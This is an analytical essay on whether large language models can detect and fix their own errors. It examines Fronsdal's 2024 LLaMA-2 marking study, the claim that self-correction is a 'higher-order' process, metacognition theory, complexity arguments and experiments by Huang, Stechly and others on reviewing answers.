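# Self-correction as a higher-order process in language models

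## The proposal and the ideas needed to test it

In research on large language models, self-correction means that a model finds and fixes an error in its own output. This ability would let people leave more of the checking to the model. It also matters for training, because some methods already replace human ratings of a model's answers with ratings from a model. If the rating model cannot tell good answers from bad ones, the training will reinforce mistakes. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether language models can correct themselves at all, and about what they would need in order to do it.

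In *Can AI Self-Correct?*, a March 2024 blog post about a student project at Stanford University, Kai Fronsdal wrote that "it may be that self-correction is a higher-order cognitive process", one that would take "a more sophisticated level of understanding" than was then possible "with these models". This was a guess. The post concluded more firmly that smaller language models cannot correct their own mathematics. The project tested one small model, so "these models" could mean only the small models of early 2024 or every language model of that date. Neither reading includes later models.

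### The study behind the suggestion

*Feedback or Autonomy?*, the course paper by Fronsdal that the post summarises, tested whether a model gives higher marks to right solutions than to wrong ones. Fronsdal used LLaMA-2 7B, a general-purpose model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, as the marker. The problems came from two standard collections, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems in seven high-school subjects). LLaMA-2 was too weak at these problems to supply the solutions, so Fronsdal took them from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, a specialist mathematics model of the same size. That model solved 86% of the GSM8K problems, and its success rate on MATH ranged from 22% in geometry to 65% in prealgebra.

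Fronsdal then used three types of prompt to have LLaMA-2 mark the solutions. LLaMA-2 had to say how confident it was that a solution was right, find mistakes, or double-check every calculation. Its answers used four scales: a percentage, a rating from 1 to 5, a plain "correct" or "incorrect", and phrases from "very confident" to "not confident". Fronsdal converted all the answers to a range of 0 to 100 and used 100 question-solution pairs for each prompt and dataset.

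LLaMA-2 gave nearly every solution a high confidence score. To check whether it scored correct solutions at least slightly higher, Fronsdal ran Mann-Whitney tests, which rank all the scores together and measure whether one group tends to rank above the other. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 indicates a real difference. Across the three prompt types and eight problem sets, the 24 p-values ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, so none of the comparisons showed a significant difference between correct and incorrect solutions.

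Fronsdal next tried to train the ability in with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing a model's original weights and training a small set of added ones. The training data were examples of feedback on answers, written by ChatGPT according to the paper and by GPT-4 according to the post. The results involve both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right, so that about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 47% of the time and assigns 47% confidence to every answer has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Fine-tuning moved LLaMA-2 some way toward that state. Its overconfidence fell, but the new p-values, from 0.11 to 0.88, again showed no separation between right and wrong answers.

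In the last part of the study, Fronsdal reviewed 120 of LLaMA-2's written reflections by hand, sorting mistakes into reasoning errors (a wrong formula, a wrong approach, a miscopied number, or something made up) and calculation errors (slips of sign, algebra or arithmetic). The model caught about 65% of the reasoning errors, but only 30% of the calculation errors according to the paper's text, or 35% according to its table. On correct solutions, it alleged a calculation error 40% of the time and a reasoning error 20% of the time. Its complaints about calculation were therefore uninformative, since it made them at least as often when the calculation was correct. Prompting the model to double-check the calculations did not help. When Fronsdal sampled feedback on the same solution several times, the model often changed its verdict.

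The tests were small and could easily have missed a weak ability. With 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, a Mann-Whitney test reaches significance only if a right solution outscores a wrong one in roughly 61% of pairs. A GSM8K sample would contain only about 14 wrong solutions, which raises the threshold to about 66%. Still, there is little sign of a weak ability, since the p-values average about 0.44, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Fronsdal called the sorting of errors "somewhat subjective", and some of the prompts told the model that the solution contained a mistake, which encourages false alarms. Fronsdal also had little computing power for tuning the training run and acknowledged that a better run or another model might do better.

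A more basic limitation is that LLaMA-2 never judged its own work. It marked DeepSeekMath's solutions, which Fronsdal conceded was "no longer true self-correction". The ability to mark another model's work is probably related to self-correction, but a model may find its own errors harder or easier to detect. They may be harder because the misconception that caused an error also leads the model to approve it, or easier because the material is familiar.

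Fronsdal expected the failure to disappear in larger models. The post calls the result "promising" and describes self-correction as an emergent behaviour, meaning one that small models lack and larger models acquire. The study included no larger model, so Fronsdal asked for experiments to test this prediction.

### Three claims in one sentence

Fronsdal's suggestion combines three claims that can be true or false separately. Claim 1 is that checking one's own work is a different capability from producing it. Claim 2 is that checking requires a deeper understanding of the subject than producing an answer does. Claim 3 is that current language models lack the understanding that checking requires. Fronsdal made claim 3 about the models of 2024, but it should now be tested on the models of late 2026.

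| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate process | Models that solve equally well differ in how well they check; training changes one ability and leaves the other alone | Skill at solving predicts skill at checking almost completely |
| 2. Deeper understanding | Models solve problems of some kind but cannot tell right from wrong solutions to the same problems | Models judge solutions well on problems that they cannot solve |
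| 3. Beyond current models | The best current models fail to correct themselves even after suitable prompting and training | A current model reliably finds and repairs its own errors with no outside help |

Claim 1 does not imply Claim 2, because proofreading is a different skill from writing, and a good proofreader may know much less about the subject than the author. Failures alone do not establish Claim 3 either. A model may check badly for reasons other than a lack of understanding, such as training that never rewarded checking or a prompt that nudged it towards changing its answer. One clear success refutes Claim 3 as a general statement, whereas a failure supports it only for the model that failed, and newer models soon replace that model.

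In Fronsdal's own results, LLaMA-2 was bad at both solving these problems and marking them. One would expect this if solving and marking were a single ability, so the results don't support Claim 1. The hand review fits poorly with Claim 2. LLaMA-2 was better at spotting wrong approaches, which takes an understanding of the problem, than at spotting calculation errors like a dropped minus sign, which mostly takes patience. Fronsdal noticed this pattern and compared the calculation errors to a needle in a haystack, but that comparison describes a search problem, which a deeper grasp of mathematics would not obviously solve. The results give Claim 3 some support, for one model.

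### What counts as self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the strictest definition of self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They call self-correction intrinsic when a model tries to fix its first response using only its own abilities, with no outside feedback. They also ask why a model that can correct an answer did not give the right one to begin with. Claim 1 would be one answer, since a separate checking process might draw on something that the first attempt did not.

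External self-correction uses new information, such as a program's output, web search results or a verdict from a proof checker (software that mechanically tests each step of a formal proof). Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, count both intrinsic and external correction as self-correction, as long as a language model does the refining at the time of use. That is a reasonable definition of a useful technique, but the intrinsic kind matters more for the three claims, because when a program reports that code crashed, the program has detected the error rather than the model.

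Some experiments give the model even more help by using an oracle label, the known right answer, to decide when it should revise. The process stops as soon as the answer is right. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a model that guesses at random and never repeats a guess will be right by the fifth try. Improvement under an oracle label is therefore no evidence that a model can detect its own errors. Huang and colleagues traced the gains in some well-known earlier work to the use of oracle labels.

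Kamoi and colleagues add two conditions for a fair test. First, the same model must write and correct the answer, since using two models cannot show whether either can improve its own answers. Fronsdal's study does not meet this condition. Second, the initial answer must be the best the model can produce. If a careless first prompt is followed by a careful one, the model will fix mistakes that a better first prompt would have prevented, and the improvement will look like self-correction.

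Self-correction has three steps: detection (noticing that something is wrong), localisation (finding the error) and repair (correcting it). Even a fair test cannot show how well a model performs each step if it reports only whether the final answer improved. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured detection and repair separately in three older models, on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku solved similar shares of the problems, 66% and 70%. Li then showed each model its own wrong solutions and asked whether they were correct. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of them as wrong, and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%. Yet when Li asked for corrections, the two models repaired nearly equal shares, 27% and 29%.

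The two models solve equally well but differ enormously in their detection scores, as Claim 1 predicts. This difference may not reflect skill at checking, because Li scored detection only on wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%, so GPT-3.5 may simply have been more inclined to call solutions wrong. We can't tell without the rate of false alarms. Claude 3 Haiku fixed far more errors than it recognised, and Li suggests that it sometimes happened to reach the right answer by solving the problem again. A repaired answer therefore does not prove that the model detected an error.

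Incorrect localisation can do harm. When Li also gave each model its own guess about where the error lay, repairs by GPT-3.5 fell from 45 to 26 of 168 errors, and those by Claude 3 Haiku fell from 43 to 19 of 148. The third model, DeepSeek-Chat, went from 5 repairs to 8 out of only 30 errors, although Li writes that the hints hurt every model. A bad hint may be worse than none if it keeps the model following the reasoning that failed.

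*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) divides self-correction into the same three steps and tries to make localisation easier. The model writes its reasoning as a series of separate thoughts, so it can identify the faulty one and restart from there. Larger models located their errors more precisely, which is the direction Fronsdal expected. The headline gains from correction, 15 to 31%, came when an oracle handled detection, so they measure only localisation and correction.

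### Monitoring and control

Psychologists study the human version of this problem under the name metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to control it. The developmental psychologist John Flavell coined the term in the 1970s by analogy with "metalanguage" (Proust, 2025, *Metacognition*).

The standard model comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides thinking into two levels. The object level carries out tasks such as recalling a name or memorising a list. The meta level contains a working model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring carries information up from the object level and updates that model. Control sends information down and makes the object level start, continue or stop an activity. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. The object level has no model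 of the meta level. Control by itself brings back no information, so a system that controls without monitoring cannot tell what effect it has had.

In a language model that corrects itself, detection and localisation would be monitoring, and the decision to revise and the repair would be control. Either can fail while the other works. Nelson and Narens mention a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no influence over it. A language model would be such a case if its internal activity registered an error but it still gave the wrong answer. In people, it is often monitoring that fails. In one of their experiments, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, then recalled 49% on the test. Their control worked as intended, because they stopped studying when they felt sure, but their judgment of what they would recall was wrong.

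For this reason Nelson and Narens treat a report of confidence as data to be explained. They compare introspection to a telescope that an optical scientist examines for distortions, rather than one that an astronomer trusts. The same caution applies to language models. A statement of 90% confidence is also output, and how it relates to whatever produced the answer is an open question. On a strong version of Claim 1, the confidence would come from an evaluation partly independent of the answer. Psychologists call this a second-order account.

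Proust describes a long dispute over how much sophistication monitoring requires. Some theorists hold that a creature has metacognition only if it can form beliefs about its own mind, while others hold that a feeling of certainty or doubt is enough if it guides what the creature does next. Children of 20 months turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is, months before they start to talk about what they think or know. This is evidence against any view that monitoring is in itself an advanced ability. It does not settle Claim 2, because knowing that one has forgotten something is far simpler than finding the flaw in a page of algebra.

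AI researchers use the word more loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, and note that many papers apply the term to any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. Using the term this way assumes what has to be shown for Claim 1, since a model that rereads its answer and writes another may be repeating the same process.

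### What "higher-order" and "understanding" mean here

Fronsdal did not say what "higher-order" meant, and the term has several uses. The loosest comes from psychology textbooks. A glossary from the publisher McGraw Hill lists thinking, language, memory, problem solving and reasoning among the "higher mental processes". Solving a mathematics problem already counts as higher-order in this sense, so the term does not distinguish solving from checking.

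Philosophers use "higher-order" to describe a relation between mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes theories in which a higher-order representation is one directed at another mental state. The term doesn't refer to difficulty, so even a dim awareness of being bored is higher-order, while a very hard theorem in number theory is not.

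In education, "higher-order" refers to a position in a ranking. Teachers often sort learning goals with Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of mental tasks from 1956. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002) gives the current order as remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Checking belongs under "evaluate", so it ranks above carrying out a known procedure and below making something new. The original version put evaluation at the top, and the revision moved it down one place. The revision also lets the categories overlap, so the order is a rough guide, but it suggests that Claim 2 could hold for some tasks and fail for others. Checking a long division may take a pupil more thought than doing it by rote, but checking an original proof should take less thought than inventing it.

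Claim 1 uses "higher-order" in the philosopher's sense, since it concerns a process directed at the model's own work. Claim 2 uses the educator's sense, since it treats checking as more demanding than producing, and Claim 3 adds that current models have not reached that level. Fronsdal's sentence moves from the first sense to the second without a break, which is part of why it sounds plausible. The study bears only on the second sense, because a model that marks another model's solutions is evaluating but not examining anything of its own.

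"Understanding" is harder to define. Krathwohl reports that Bloom's original group considered the word and dropped it, because teachers who wanted pupils to "really" understand could mean almost anything on the scale. The revised taxonomy uses it, but divides it into acts that a teacher can set and mark, including explaining, inferring, comparing and giving examples. Experiments can test models on the same acts. We can say that a model understands a worked solution to the extent that it can explain why a given step follows, infer how the answer would change if a number in the problem changed, and recognise when two differently worded solutions use the same method.

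None of these tests requires the model to judge whether the solution is correct, because if finding the error were itself the test of understanding, Claim 2 would be true by definition. Checking whether the model can solve the problem unaided is easier, since it needs only an answer key, but it is a rougher measure of understanding. A model can reach the right answer by recalling a similar problem from its training data, in which case a correct solution is weak evidence of understanding.

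## Theoretical arguments about checking and solving

Some arguments about Claims 1 and 2 come from theory. Psychologists have worked out what a decision-maker needs to notice its own mistakes, and computer scientists know many problems whose solutions take far less work to check than to find. Both lines of work began outside the study of language models, so applying them here requires extra assumptions.

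### Noticing one's own mistake

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three mathematical models of confidence. In their running example, a person says whether something moved left or right. The senses provide a noisy reading, centered on +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion. This reading is the action variable because it determines the answer, which is "right" if the reading is above zero and "left" otherwise. The person then uses a second number, the evaluation variable, to rate the chance that the answer was correct. The models differ in where this second number comes from.

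In the first-order model, the two numbers are the same. Suppose the reading is +0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then gives a 73% chance that the motion was rightward, so the person answers "right" with 73% confidence. A reading of +0.05 gives 52%. Confidence in the chosen answer cannot fall below 50%, because any reading that favoured "left" would have produced the answer "left". The person can therefore be very unsure but can never conclude that the other answer was better.

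The post-decisional model adds evidence that arrives after the choice. If a reading of −1.5 follows the original +0.5, the total is −1.0, and confidence in the answer "right" drops to 12%, so the person can now see the mistake. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* describes a similar process in people. In brain recordings, evidence kept building up after they had committed to an answer, even when they had nothing further to look at.

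In the second-order model, a decision and the confidence in it rest on two related but distinct readings of the evidence. Fleming and Daw introduce the model with two people who watch the same motion. One answers a question about it, and the other rates how likely that answer is to be right. The rater cannot see the first person's reading and has to infer it from the answer, their own reading and a sense of how reliable each reading tends to be. Fleming and Daw propose that people judge their own decisions in the same way.

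The answer then becomes evidence. A rater with a reading of zero cannot tell which way the motion went, but in one simulation still has about 70% confidence in the answer, because the person who gave it is usually right. The model therefore predicts that people will judge their own accuracy better after answering than before. Fleming and Daw found this pattern in an earlier experiment with anagrams, and *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports it in two more experiments.

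The rater catches fewer errors when the noise in the two readings is more closely correlated. Suppose the first person is right 84% of the time and the rater's reading is equally noisy. If the noise in the two readings is unrelated, the equations imply that the rater will judge 57% of the wrong answers to be probably wrong, and only 3% of the right ones. With a correlation of 0.6, the rater catches about 30% of the errors. As the correlation approaches 1, the two readings become identical and the share of errors caught falls to zero.

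In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) apply this framework to language models. The action variable becomes the set of probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable next word, these probabilities favour the chosen answer by construction, so they cannot also show that a different answer was better. Error detection therefore needs a second signal. Kumaran and colleagues report finding one in two models, in the activity just after the answer ends.

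The impossibility does not cover every case. When there are many possible answers, a first-order model may give its top answer a probability of only 30%, and can then correctly report that this answer is probably wrong, even though it has no better one. A first-order account can therefore still explain why a model tends to have low confidence in its wrong answers. Chatbots also often choose words partly at random, and when this produces an unlikely word, the original probabilities are enough to identify the slip.

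Under the framework, Claim 1 is a question of degree rather than yes or no, because the correlation can take any value. The framework also shows that noticing an error is weak evidence for a dedicated checking process, because in the post-decisional model extra time alone is enough to notice errors. Even the second-order model does not specify whether the second reading comes from a separate pathway, from the same activity a moment later, or from a noisy copy of it.

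The framework does not support Claim 2. A rater can catch errors while being worse at the task. With twice as much noise in the rater's reading, the rater alone would be right only 69% of the time, but would still catch 12% of the first person's errors if the two people's noise were unrelated. The rater's evidence is worse, but it helps here because it is different.

### The argument from computational complexity

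NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A standard example is colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. With 20 countries, there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign the colours but at most 54 pairs of neighbours, so checking a finished colouring takes at most 54 comparisons. Some methods solve the problem without trying every colouring, but for the hardest problems in NP nobody has found a method that stays fast as the problems grow. Most researchers think none exists, though this is unproved.

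If the same asymmetry held for language models, Claim 2 would be false for these problems. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) wrote a program that checks colourings with a single loop, comparing the colours at the two ends of each connection. The program has no method for finding a colouring.

The argument does not apply to every problem. "No three-colouring exists" may be a true answer, but it gives no colouring to check. Similarly, if the answer to a word problem is just "42", with no steps shown, the only way to check it may be to solve the problem again.

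Kambhampati and co-workers object to the argument even for problems whose answers can be checked quickly. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what language models do as approximate retrieval, in which a model reconstructs likely text word by word from what it absorbed in training and does not run a procedure that is guaranteed to find a solution. Complexity theory counts the steps of procedures that always give the right result. A model that guesses a colouring and then guesses whether it is correct has run neither a solving procedure nor a checking procedure, so we can't infer which guess will be better by comparing the steps those procedures take. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), made the same point. Stechly and colleagues add that GPT-4 mostly did worse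 on puzzles and planning problems when it checked its own answers.

This reply shows only that a model's verdicts are not necessarily correct just because checking is easy in principle. Checking may still be easier for models than solving.

Stechly and colleagues say that complexity is irrelevant only to the extent that models are doing approximate retrieval. Kambhampati's evidence that they are comes from models up to GPT-4, whose planning scores collapsed when the experimenters disguised the names of objects and actions. A model that writes out its work can carry out the check by going through the 54 pairs of neighbours one at a time. The number of steps then matters again, because 54 comparisons fit on a page or two and a search through billions of colourings does not. The argument that complexity is irrelevant is strongest when the model gives its verdict in a single word.

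### Filtering a model's own answers

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) quantify this loose idea in *Mind the Gap*. The model writes many answers to each question and scores each one, and a filter discards those with low scores. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of the original set.

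Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and the filter keeps 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. About 52% of the surviving answers are right, a gap of 12 percentage points over the unfiltered answers. If the filter kept 80% of both, the gap would be zero, even if the individual verdicts looked sensible. The gap is sure to be positive if, on every question, right answers tend to get more weight than wrong ones. The filter therefore has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and just accepting more or fewer answers doesn't help. The model's answers to a question also have to vary, because otherwise the filter has nothing to choose between.

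Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from several families of models. On school mathematics, the smallest models had a gap of zero or below with nearly every scoring method, although they could solve some of the problems. These included Llama-2 7B, the model Fronsdal used as a marker. In larger models, with suitable scoring methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with training compute. When one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger with stronger judges and smaller with stronger solvers, presumably because stronger solvers' mistakes were harder to spot.

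A positive gap does not establish Claim 1. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts and spreads the rest over various wrong answers, a filter that keeps only the most frequent answer will be right every time. The filter uses only the tendencies that produced the answers, so its signal is first-order. The gap's steady growth with training compute also suggests that judging improves along with general capability.

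Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four sudoku puzzles, which are easy to check. Qwen-2 7B solved 2% of them and gained nothing from filtering. The 72-billion-parameter version solved only 9%, but filtering raised its accuracy by 17 points, to about 26%. The larger model could therefore usefully check solutions to puzzles it usually failed to solve, contrary to Claim 2. The smaller model's failure suggests, as Song and colleagues conclude, that checking requires some minimum reasoning ability, but that minimum can still be lower than what solving requires.

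On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point, even for a model that answered 41% correctly. They reason that a second look adds little because a model either learned a fact in training or did not. However, in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. They trained eight models on invented facts and tested them throughout training. At some stages, the models verified facts well above chance while producing almost none. Later training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to produce the facts much more than their ability to verify them.

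The two studies can both be right, because they used different wrong answers. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes, which are the wrong answers it is most likely to give. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves. The Davidson results count against Claim 2 for simple facts, since a model could recognise answers it could not yet recall. They are weaker evidence for Claim 1. Choosing between "yes" and "no" takes less information than producing a name, so a model relying on one memory that strengthens during training and then fades could answer the yes-or-no question before it can produce the name, and still answer it after it no longer can.

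### From bad judgement to bad answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model that judges validity badly must also generate errors. The proof concerns base models, which have been trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. It divides all plausible statements into valid and false ones, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones.

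They then turn the model into a judge. Half of the statements in its test come from the same source as the training text, and half are false statements picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of test statements misjudged − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false statements) − δ

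where δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements that the judge would accept and how often such statements occur in the source.

If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement more than an even share of probability, so it will sometimes generate it. If the judge rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the source, about 10% of a well-calibrated model's output also consists of statements to which it gives similarly low probability. Nearly all of those are false when false statements far outnumber valid ones. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the test contributes only half of the judge's score.

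For birthdays, the middle term is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the judge misjudges 20% of the test statements and δ is close to zero, at least 39% of the birthdays the model generates will be wrong.

Errors in the training text would probably cause more errors in the model's output. Training a model to predict text naturally makes it calibrated, but later training can destroy that calibration, and a model that mostly answers "I don't know" can avoid errors altogether. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models.

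Under these assumptions, the theorem counts against Claim 2, because a model that rarely generates false statements must also be good at this kind of judging. But the judging relies on the model's own probability for the statement, the same signal that generates its answers. The theorem involves no separate process, so it does not support Claim 1.

It also has little bearing on self-correction, because random false statements are easier to reject than a model's own mistakes. A model could produce the same false statement in half its outputs, and accept it every time it checked, yet still sort valid statements from random false ones almost perfectly.

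### Shared knowledge and shared failures

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that, in many intellectual tasks, doing well takes the same knowledge as judging how well one has done. Someone who does not know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences and fail to see what is wrong with them. If that is generally true, Claim 1 fails, because checking and producing would be the same ability. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, point out that Kruger and Dunning's argument amounts to Fleming and Daw's first-order model, and they tested it on 151 university students and graduates.

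The participants solved 90 puzzles, each time choosing the missing piece of a pattern from two options and then rating their confidence. McIntosh and colleagues separated two aspects of self-judgement: sensitivity, their term for discrimination, and efficiency, which is how much of the information behind the answers also reaches the confidence ratings. Sensitivity rose with skill at the puzzles (correlation 0.66), but efficiency had no statistically significant correlation with skill (−0.13).

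Weaker solvers thus had less information to judge with, but used it about as well as stronger solvers did. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that solving and judging draw on common information, and find no sign that they share a mechanism. This supports part of Kruger and Dunning's argument and is compatible with a modest version of Claim 1. However, the test could have missed a weak link, because efficiency is a ratio with solving skill in the denominator, which tends to push the correlation downwards.

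*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) makes the related argument that a language model evaluating its own answer relies on the same training data and has the same blind spots as when it generated the answer. If the evaluator tends to fail on exactly the questions where the generator failed, its approval is weak evidence that the answer is correct. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the correlation between the two readings is close to 1.

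One of Brilliant's results limits how much evidence an evaluator's approval can provide. If an evaluator accepts 99% of wrong answers, its approval provides at most 0.014 bits of evidence that an answer is right, which could raise someone's confidence from 50% to only about 50.3%. With the detection rates that Li measured, the same formula limits Claude 3 Haiku's approval of its own solutions to 0.15 bits and GPT-3.5's to 2.5 bits. The limit applies only to approval. If an evaluator accepts 99% of wrong answers but never rejects a right one, any answer it rejects is wrong.

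Brilliant's other main result is that an evaluator's score cannot provide more information about correctness than the shared blind spots do, and that repeating the evaluation does not help. The proof assumes that, once we know the answer and the blind spots, the score carries no further information about whether the answer is right. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. The evaluator also has the question, and most checks work by comparing the answer with it.

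Information theory also does not account for the effort of extracting information. Dividing 91 by 7 shows that 91 is not prime. In information-theoretic terms this adds nothing, because the number itself already determines whether it is prime, but someone who has not tried the division still learns from it. An evaluation can likewise help by doing work that the first attempt did not do.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding a whole number that gives 130 when added to its own cube takes some trial and error, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 5 works. Grammar has no such easy check, which is why it suits Kruger and Dunning's argument. Kumaran and colleagues compare finding and checking an answer to recalling and recognising a name. When a model writes the first word of an answer, the rest does not yet exist, but once the answer is complete, the model can process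 it together with the question. Greedy decoding also leaves room for improvement, because choosing the most probable word at each step does not always produce the most probable answer.

Checking an answer in a fresh context can also help because a mistaken line of argument no longer influences the evaluation. Brilliant recommends giving the answer, without the reasoning that led to it, to a new instance of the same model. This removes only the failures that come from the context. If the model learned a false date in training, every new instance will have learned it too.

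More computation can also help a model use knowledge it already has. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. However, Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models did not meaningfully change how accurately they produced facts, or their overall accuracy in verifying them.

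## Experiments that ask a model to review its own answer

The most direct way to test self-correction is to ask a model a question, ask it to review its answer, and compare its accuracy before and after the review. This takes only two or three prompts. Much of the argument over Claim 3 depends on this comparison, which is harder to interpret than it looks.

### The arithmetic of revision

Let p be the share of questions that the model answers correctly at first. During the review it fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

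p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

Review raises accuracy only if f, the share of wrong answers it fixes, is greater than b × p/(1 − p), where b is the share of right answers it spoils and p is the accuracy before review. At p = 0.60 there are three right answers for every two wrong ones, so f must exceed 1.5b, while at p = 0.95 the ratio is 19 to 1 and f must exceed 19b. A model that starts at 95% accuracy and spoils 3% of its right answers must therefore fix 57% of its wrong ones to stay at 95%.

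Accuracy can therefore fall even when a model detects errors well. Suppose a model objects to 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. It corrects half of the wrong answers it objects to and changes every right answer it objects to into a wrong one, so f = 0.30 and b = 0.05. With the same ability to detect errors, review would raise an initial accuracy of 60% to 69% but lower an initial accuracy of 95% to about 92%.

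A rise in accuracy after review does not necessarily mean that the model checked its first answer. Suppose it ignores that answer and tries the question again, with the same chance of being right. Its accuracy stays the same on average, so f and b fall on the break-even line. If its initial accuracy is p = 0.60 and all questions are equally hard, it fixes 60% of its wrong answers (f) and spoils 40% of its right ones (b). It therefore fixes a larger share than it spoils without checking anything. If the second attempt is more careful, accuracy rises, still without any checking. Separate values of f and b are more informative than the overall change in accuracy, but even they cannot always distinguish checking from trying again.

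### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Huang and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). Each model answered, wrote a review of its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds.

The first experiments repeated earlier ones that relied on oracle labels. The oracle stops the model from revising right answers, so b is zero and every wrong answer corrected by luck raises accuracy. GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, so it corrected 57% of its wrong answers. The questions have five options, so guessing randomly among the untried ones would have corrected 50% in two rounds.

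Without the oracle, no model finished above its starting accuracy on any of the three datasets:

| Model and dataset | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

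Some of these falls are stronger evidence than others of how well a model can detect its errors. GPT-4 got only nine of 200 GSM8K questions wrong, so even if it had fixed all nine, spoiling ten of its 191 right answers would have lowered its score. Its loss of eight answers in the first round is therefore weak evidence of whether it can detect errors. The other two models spoiled a much larger share of their right answers. Llama-2 must have spoiled at least 30% of them to fall from 62% to 43.5%, and GPT-3.5 must have spoiled about half on CommonSenseQA. If GPT-3.5 had answered the questions afresh instead of reviewing its answers, it would have scored about 76% again. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so a request for review can push the model towards one of them.

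Huang and colleagues also reran an experiment from Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. In the original study, self-correction raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%, but the first prompt had not clearly stated that the text should include all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, GPT-3.5 used 82% of the words on its first attempt, and the same self-correction procedure then lowered the share to 75%.

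Improvements that look like self-correction can also come from extra attempts. On GSM8K, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

Stechly and colleagues ran GPT-4 in a longer loop, in which the model proposed a solution, judged it, and tried again if it judged the solution wrong, for up to 15 rounds. They used 100 problems of each of four types. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring is the general form of the map-colouring problem. In Blocksworld, the player finds a series of moves that stacks blocks in a given arrangement, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names of objects and actions disguised. The researchers tested GPT-4's verdicts separately, on larger sets of right and wrong solutions.

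| Problem | Solved at first attempt | Solved after self-review | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 3% | 0.5% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly everything and was no more likely to accept a correct colouring than a wrong one, so it had no useful ability to detect errors, even though a check takes only a short series of comparisons. In Blocksworld it clearly could detect errors, and review raised its score by 15 points, an early exception to the rule that models cannot correct themselves. But it lost this ability in Mystery Blocksworld, which changes the names, and rejected 97% of correct plans. The logic of the check is the same in both versions, so GPT-4 was relying on familiar words, which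 supports Claim 3 for that model.

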